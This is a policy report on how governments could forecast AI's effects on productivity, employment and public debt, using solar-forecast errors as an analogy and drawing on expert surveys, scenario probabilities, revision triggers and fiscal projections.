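Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or overall employment by now, and none has appeared. But a Stanford study reported in *The Wire* found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 19 percent relative to less exposed ones.

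### How far solar is a guide

Solar is a good comparison for AI capabilities. Solar costs had fallen quickly for decades, yet most experts and models still predicted much slower progress. AI benchmark scores have likewise risen fast for years, and many forecasters have expected the gains to slow. Official economic forecasts also put AI's effect close to past experience, much as the IEA forecast solar additions close to the latest year's level.

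Unlike solar capacity, which can be measured in gigawatts in both 2010 and 2025, AI progress has no constant unit. A benchmark stops being useful as scores approach 100 percent, and testers then replace it with a harder one. METR's measure has no ceiling, but it covers only software tasks. Experience curves need a cost per unit and a count of units produced, so forecasters cannot simply fit one to AI capabilities.

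The IEA's best-known error concerned how much solar power the world would install, which is closer to a measure of adoption than of capability. Customers already knew how to use the electricity that solar plants supply, whereas businesses often have to change how they work to benefit from AI. Rapid technical progress is therefore weaker evidence of rapid adoption for AI than it was for solar.

AI capabilities could exceed most forecasts for several years while CBO's growth forecast stayed nearly right, just as the IEA projected total energy demand well but badly underestimated solar. But if AI added 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth instead of 0.1, CBO's rule of thumb implies that deficits would be about $600 billion smaller over ten years.

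### If AI speeds up AI research

None of the past cases closely parallels a technology that does the research to improve itself. Rising solar sales made panels cheaper, which raised sales further, but people still had to design the panels and build the factories. The nearest precedent is probably computers, which have long helped engineers design better computers, but American productivity growth did not keep accelerating during the computer boom.

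How much this feedback matters depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose some measure of AI capability now doubles in seven months. The table shows how long further doublings take if the doubling time stays the same, or if it shrinks or grows by 10 percent with each doubling.

| Time per doubling | First three doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
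| Shrinks by 10% each time | 19 months | 46 months |
| Stays at seven months | 21 months | 70 months |
| Grows by 10% each time | 23 months | 112 months |

If the doubling time kept shrinking at that rate, infinitely many doublings would take less than six years. Physical limits would stop this first, but the arithmetic shows why a forecast that extends a steady trend could be far too low or far too high.

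The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that it was speeding up software research less than their scenario had projected, mainly because they had overestimated its contribution at the start. In the 2025 survey, AI beat a human expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Epoch AI cautions that these problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research, which involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

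An acceleration would be slow to show up in capability data alone. After three doublings, the three paths in the table are only about two months apart. That gap would be hard to detect because a single model release can double METR's measure, as one did in the spring of 2026.

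## Ways for governments to forecast when a break is possible

Data may not reveal a break until years later, so governments need forecasts that help them plan before anyone knows whether a trend has broken. The main proposals are to attach probabilities to scenarios, publish what evidence would trigger a revision, forecast the technology separately, score experts on their accuracy, collect more timely data on AI use, and break down past errors by cause. Official agencies already do parts of this, but none of these changes would let a forecaster predict the date of a break.

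### Scenarios with probabilities

Suppose a budget office thinks productivity will grow at one of three rates over the next ten years. These numbers are invented.

| Productivity growth per year | Probability | Rise in output per hour after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 70% | 16% |
| 2.5% | 25% | 28% |
| 6% | 5% | 79% |

The median is 1.5 percent, because more than half of the probability is on that rate. The mean is higher:

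0.70 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.975 percent

An office that publishes only the median will usually be right, but all its misses will be underestimates. Over many such decades, it would underestimate productivity growth by an average of 0.475 points. By CBO's rule of thumb, that much additional growth would reduce deficits by about $1.4 trillion over ten years, although the rule is unreliable for a case as extreme as 6 percent.

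If the office published the mean instead, growth would fall short of the forecast 70 percent of the time, and a government that had already spent the expected revenue would have to borrow or raise taxes. The mean also depends heavily on the least certain number in the table. If the office moved 5 percentage points of probability from the slowest case to the fastest, the mean would rise to 2.2 percent. A finance ministry might therefore set taxes using the median, while the managers of unemployment insurance prepare for the 6 percent case, in which many more people might have to change jobs.

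Critics of published probabilities worry about political pressure. A minister who wants to spend more could ask the office to raise the 5 percent probability to 10 percent, which would be worth nearly $700 billion by CBO's rule, and nobody could prove the new figure wrong. But single forecasts attract pressure too, as the 2025 dispute over the OBR's downgrade showed. An agency can reduce the temptation by basing official budget totals on the median path and using the other cases to test spending plans.

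Scenarios without probabilities are easier to ignore, and they let each reader pick a favorite. Including probabilities doesn't guarantee that ministers will use them. British ministers treat the OBR's forecast as a pass or a fail even though it comes with probabilities. A government could give probabilities a formal role, for example by requiring a 60 percent chance of meeting its debt target. That would make ministers pay attention, but it would also give them more reason to pressure the forecasters.

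### What experts expect at each pace of AI progress

Karger and colleagues show how a government could obtain such probabilities. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each person estimated the chance that AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid, and then forecast the economy under each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

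The table shows the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts of annual growth in the five years to 2030.

| Pace of AI progress | Probability | Economic growth | Labor productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The three forecasts of economic growth, weighted by their probabilities, average about 2.5 percent, the same as the overall forecast. The unlikely case matters much less here than in the invented example, because the median economist expects only 3.3 percent growth even if progress is rapid. Economists are far from sure of that figure, though. When the researchers pooled the economists' ranges, the middle 80 percent of outcomes under rapid progress ran from 1.2 to 6.4 percent. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects 3.5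 percent growth in the late 2040s, while the AI specialists expect 5.3 percent.

The productivity forecasts are less consistent. Their weighted average is 2.4 percent, but the overall forecast is 2.0 percent, the same as the forecast for slow progress. Medians do not have to average out exactly, but a gap this large suggests that some economists left their own views about AI out of their overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues think respondents may have relied too much on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

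About 79 percent of the variance in the forecasts of economic growth to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress. Another 16 percent came from disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about the pace itself. Economists who agreed about AI still differed on how quickly businesses would adopt it, how many new jobs would replace lost ones and how regulators would respond. Some of this disagreement may really be about AI, because each scenario combines software with robots and respondents may have pictured different systems.

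Only about 3 percent of invited experts completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. AI has kept improving quickly since then, so slow progress probably deserves less weight now than the survey gave it. In February 2026, a separate panel had already given rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

### What the scenarios imply for government debt

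The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, used the survey to project the federal debt. It assumed that productivity would grow by 2.5 percent a year for five years, up from 1.8 percent over the last decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). People can easily drop the condition from a conditional forecast when they repeat it. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, calls 2.5 percent the median expectation of the surveyed economists, but it is their forecast for moderate AI progress, which they gave a 47 percent chance.

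*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) covers the next thirty years. Elmendorf directed CBO from 2009 to 2015. The paper's four scenarios add 0.5 or 1 percentage point to CBO's projection of annual TFP growth, on top of the 0.1 points that CBO already attributes to AI. The table compares both studies and gives debt as a percentage of GDP.

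| Scenario | Debt in the study's baseline | Debt in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Yale, 2035** | | |
| Full employment | 118% | 100% |
| Fewer people in the labor force, $5,500 a year in support for each displaced worker | 118% | 108% |
| The same, with about $42,000 a year in support | 118% | 112% |
| **Dynan and colleagues, 2056** | | |
| TFP growth +0.5 points, all incomes gain in proportion | 175% | 136% |
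| The same growth, all gains go to the top fifth of earners, with or without job losses | 175% | 126% |
| TFP growth +1 point, major job losses, all gains go to capital owners in the top fifth | 175% | 126% |
| The same growth and job losses, gains go to both capital and labor in the top fifth | 175% | 81% |

The debt is 101 percent of GDP today, so it rises in most of these scenarios. If all the gains go to capital, doubling the extra TFP growth makes no difference to the debt, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15 percent on those gains, compared with 25.9 percent on the top fifth's income as a whole. So a productivity forecast alone, even one with probabilities, would be a poor guide to the budget.

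Most of the improvement also depends on Congress leaving the law unchanged. In the scenario where all incomes gain, debt falls by 39 points relative to the baseline. Of these, 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue relative to GDP. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. In the past, Congress has kept many kinds of spending roughly stable relative to GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the gain may be illusory. The projection again assumes current law, which in this case probably makes the debt look too low.

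*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings paper by Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), reaches similar conclusions about annual deficits. It estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit from roughly 6 to 2 percent of GDP by 2036. But five side effects could cancel more than half the gain: longer lives, support for displaced workers, a shift toward lightly taxed capital income, higher interest rates and an AI arms race. Bove (2026), in *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, reports that these effects would reduce the gain from $2.2 trillion to $1 trillion or less. In the more disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people would be working by 2036.

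Other estimates are also modest. In July, the Budget Lab found that a shift of income from labor to capital would limit the fiscal benefit, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Third Way applied CBO's rules of thumb to a much lower forecast of AI's effect on productivity and found that debt would be only about $435 billion lower by 2035. An OECD official told The Financial Express that if AI caused a surge in productivity and also raised employment, debt across member countries would fall by 10 percentage points of GDP, from the roughly 150 percent that the OECD expects in 2036.

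Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to their scenarios, which they say would be "exceedingly difficult". All four scenarios assume faster growth than CBO does, so a reader who treated them as the full range of outcomes would conclude that debt is certain to be lower than CBO projects. Yet Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might have only small effects. Elmendorf has a rough view of the odds, and told The Center Square that in his own forecast he would "put in a bigger boost" than CBO's 0.1 points.

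Some policies are useful in so many scenarios that their value hardly depends on how likely each one is. Elmendorf would start with training and job placement for people who lose work for any reason. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 72 percent of economists supported retraining, the most for any of the six policies.

### Published triggers for revising a trend

With a published trigger, an agency announces in advance what evidence will make it change its trend. If it already has scenarios with probabilities, it can update them with Bayes' rule:

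new probability ∝ old probability × how likely the new data are in that scenario

Suppose productivity in the invented example grows by an average of 2.5 percent in the first three years, and yearly growth again has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. That result is about a third as likely if the true trend is 1.5 percent as if it is 2.5 percent. The probability of a 1.5 percent trend therefore falls from 70 to about 50 percent, and the probability of a 2.5 percent trend rises from 25 to about 50 percent. The usual two-standard-error test would take nearly six years to detect the same shift.

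The calculation also reduces the chance of 6 percent growth to almost zero, but only because it assumes that each trend begins immediately. If very fast growth would start only after businesses had reorganized around AI, three years of ordinary growth would be little evidence against it. Forecasters therefore need to give each scenario a start date as well as a probability.

A simpler trigger would raise the forecast whenever productivity growth averages at least one percentage point above it over three years. If underlying growth hasn't changed, this would still happen by chance in about 7 percent of three-year periods, so the chance of at least one false alarm in nine years is about one in five. If underlying growth has risen by one point, the trigger has a 50 percent chance of detecting it in the first three years. Raising the threshold to 1.5 points cuts false alarms to under 2 percent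 of periods, but it also lowers the chance of detecting a one-point rise in the first three years to less than 25 percent.

How cautious to be depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability of a break, revising the forecast is worthwhile when:

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed break)

If a false alarm does twice as much damage as a missed break, the agency should wait until the probability of a break reaches two-thirds before changing its forecast. A budget office might reasonably demand more evidence before raising its forecast than before cutting it, because governments find extra spending hard to reverse. Its forecasts would then tend to be too low, and it should disclose this.

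The OBR already publishes a threshold for counting a policy's effect on the economy, and CBO's weighted average changes gradually as old years drop out. Neither is a trigger for recognizing a break. A trigger might have reduced the arguments about timing in 2025, since the OBR could have pointed to a rule it had set earlier. The rule would also have had to specify which data to use, because measures of British productivity differed widely that year. The evidence for triggers is still mostly arithmetic and hindcasts of fast-adapting methods, such as the test on British productivity.

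### A separate technology forecast

An agency can also forecast what AI will be able to do and use that forecast in its economic model. If the economic forecast later fails, the agency can see whether it misjudged the technology or the technology's effects. The EIA uses learning rates for power plants this way, although it underestimated how far costs would fall and so projected too little construction.

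Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, do the same for AI up to 2030. Their model starts with the share of cognitive work that AI automates and calculates the effects on output, wages and unemployment. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper comes from an institute that belongs to the AI company Anthropic. The paper does not show which scenario is most likely, but a government could replace the assumptions about AI with its own.

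Even a perfect technology forecast would leave most of the uncertainty about economic growth. In Karger and colleagues' survey, knowing whether AI progress would be rapid would reduce the variance in economists' growth forecasts by only about 5 percent on average. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that put different inputs into the same formula. Daron Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's imply 0.5 to 1.3 points, at least seven times as much. If an agency published such inputs separately, outsiders could check each one as data arrived.

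### Expert panels scored on accuracy

Researchers usually score a probability forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one expert gives each of many events a 5 percent chance and another gives each 20 percent. When an event does not happen, the first expert scores 0.0025 and the second 0.04. When an event happens, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.64. If the true chance is 5 percent, the first expert is better, but it takes about 34 independent events before the expected difference in their scores reaches two standard errors.

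A government cannot wait for 34 decades of productivity growth to score its panel. It would have to use dozens of shorter questions, such as next year's AI use in particular industries, and hope that people who do well on those also forecast well over longer periods. The questions should be closely related to the subject, because superforecasters with excellent records on other topics underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than specialists did.

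Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours. At that rate, fees for a panel of 100 would be at most $100,000 a round, so money is not the main obstacle. CBO already consults a panel of economic advisers, and people at a CBO seminar commented on the survey. The economists in the survey expected TFP to grow by 1.2 percent a year up to 2030, compared with CBO's forecast of 0.8 percent. Publishing both forecasts and scoring them later would show whether the panel adds anything to CBO's forecast.

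### Faster data on AI use

The Bank of England already asks firms how AI has affected their productivity. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, reports that businesses in the Bank's regular survey estimated that AI had raised their productivity by around 0.5 percent over three years. The Bank calculates that this added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth from early 2024, and concludes that the evidence so far shows only a modest effect. An effect this small would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the yearly totals.

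A survey avoids this noise, but firms have to guess what they would have produced without AI, so the estimate is most useful when tracked over time. If the reported gain doubled from one year to the next, the Bank would have reason to reconsider its forecast long before the change was clear in the national accounts.

Luck, who doubts that AI caused the recent growth in American productivity, also wants better statistics on AI. According to Huxiu, members of both parties in Congress have proposed a bill to improve them. Another bipartisan bill would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI, but it had been stuck in a Senate committee for months when The Center Square reported on it in July 2026. Elmendorf favors more data in general but doubts that anyone can reliably distinguish layoffs caused by AI from other layoffs. Data on how many hours people use AI, and for which tasks, would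 avoid that problem.

### Past errors by cause

The EIA, CBO, OBR and BLS already publish reviews of their errors and discuss the causes. They could measure each cause more exactly by rerunning the old model and correcting one input at a time. Suppose an agency projects 50 GW of solar power and the outcome is 100 GW. Rerunning the model with the actual tax credits gives 70 GW, and adding the actual costs gives 90 GW. Policy then explains 20 GW of the error and costs explain another 20 GW, while the last 10 GW must come from the model itself or from other inputs.

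The split between costs and policy can depend on which is corrected first. If correcting costs first gives a forecast of 65 GW, costs explain only 15 GW and policy explains 25 GW, so the agency should publish the splits from both orders or their average. The agency also has to keep old versions of its models working, which takes staff time.

Such a review would show how much of a forecast's error came from assuming that current law would not change. CBO did something similar in 2012 for its 2001 surplus projection. But publishing errors does not by itself improve the next forecast. BLS has evaluated its projections for decades, yet the small margin by which they beat a naive model has hardly changed.
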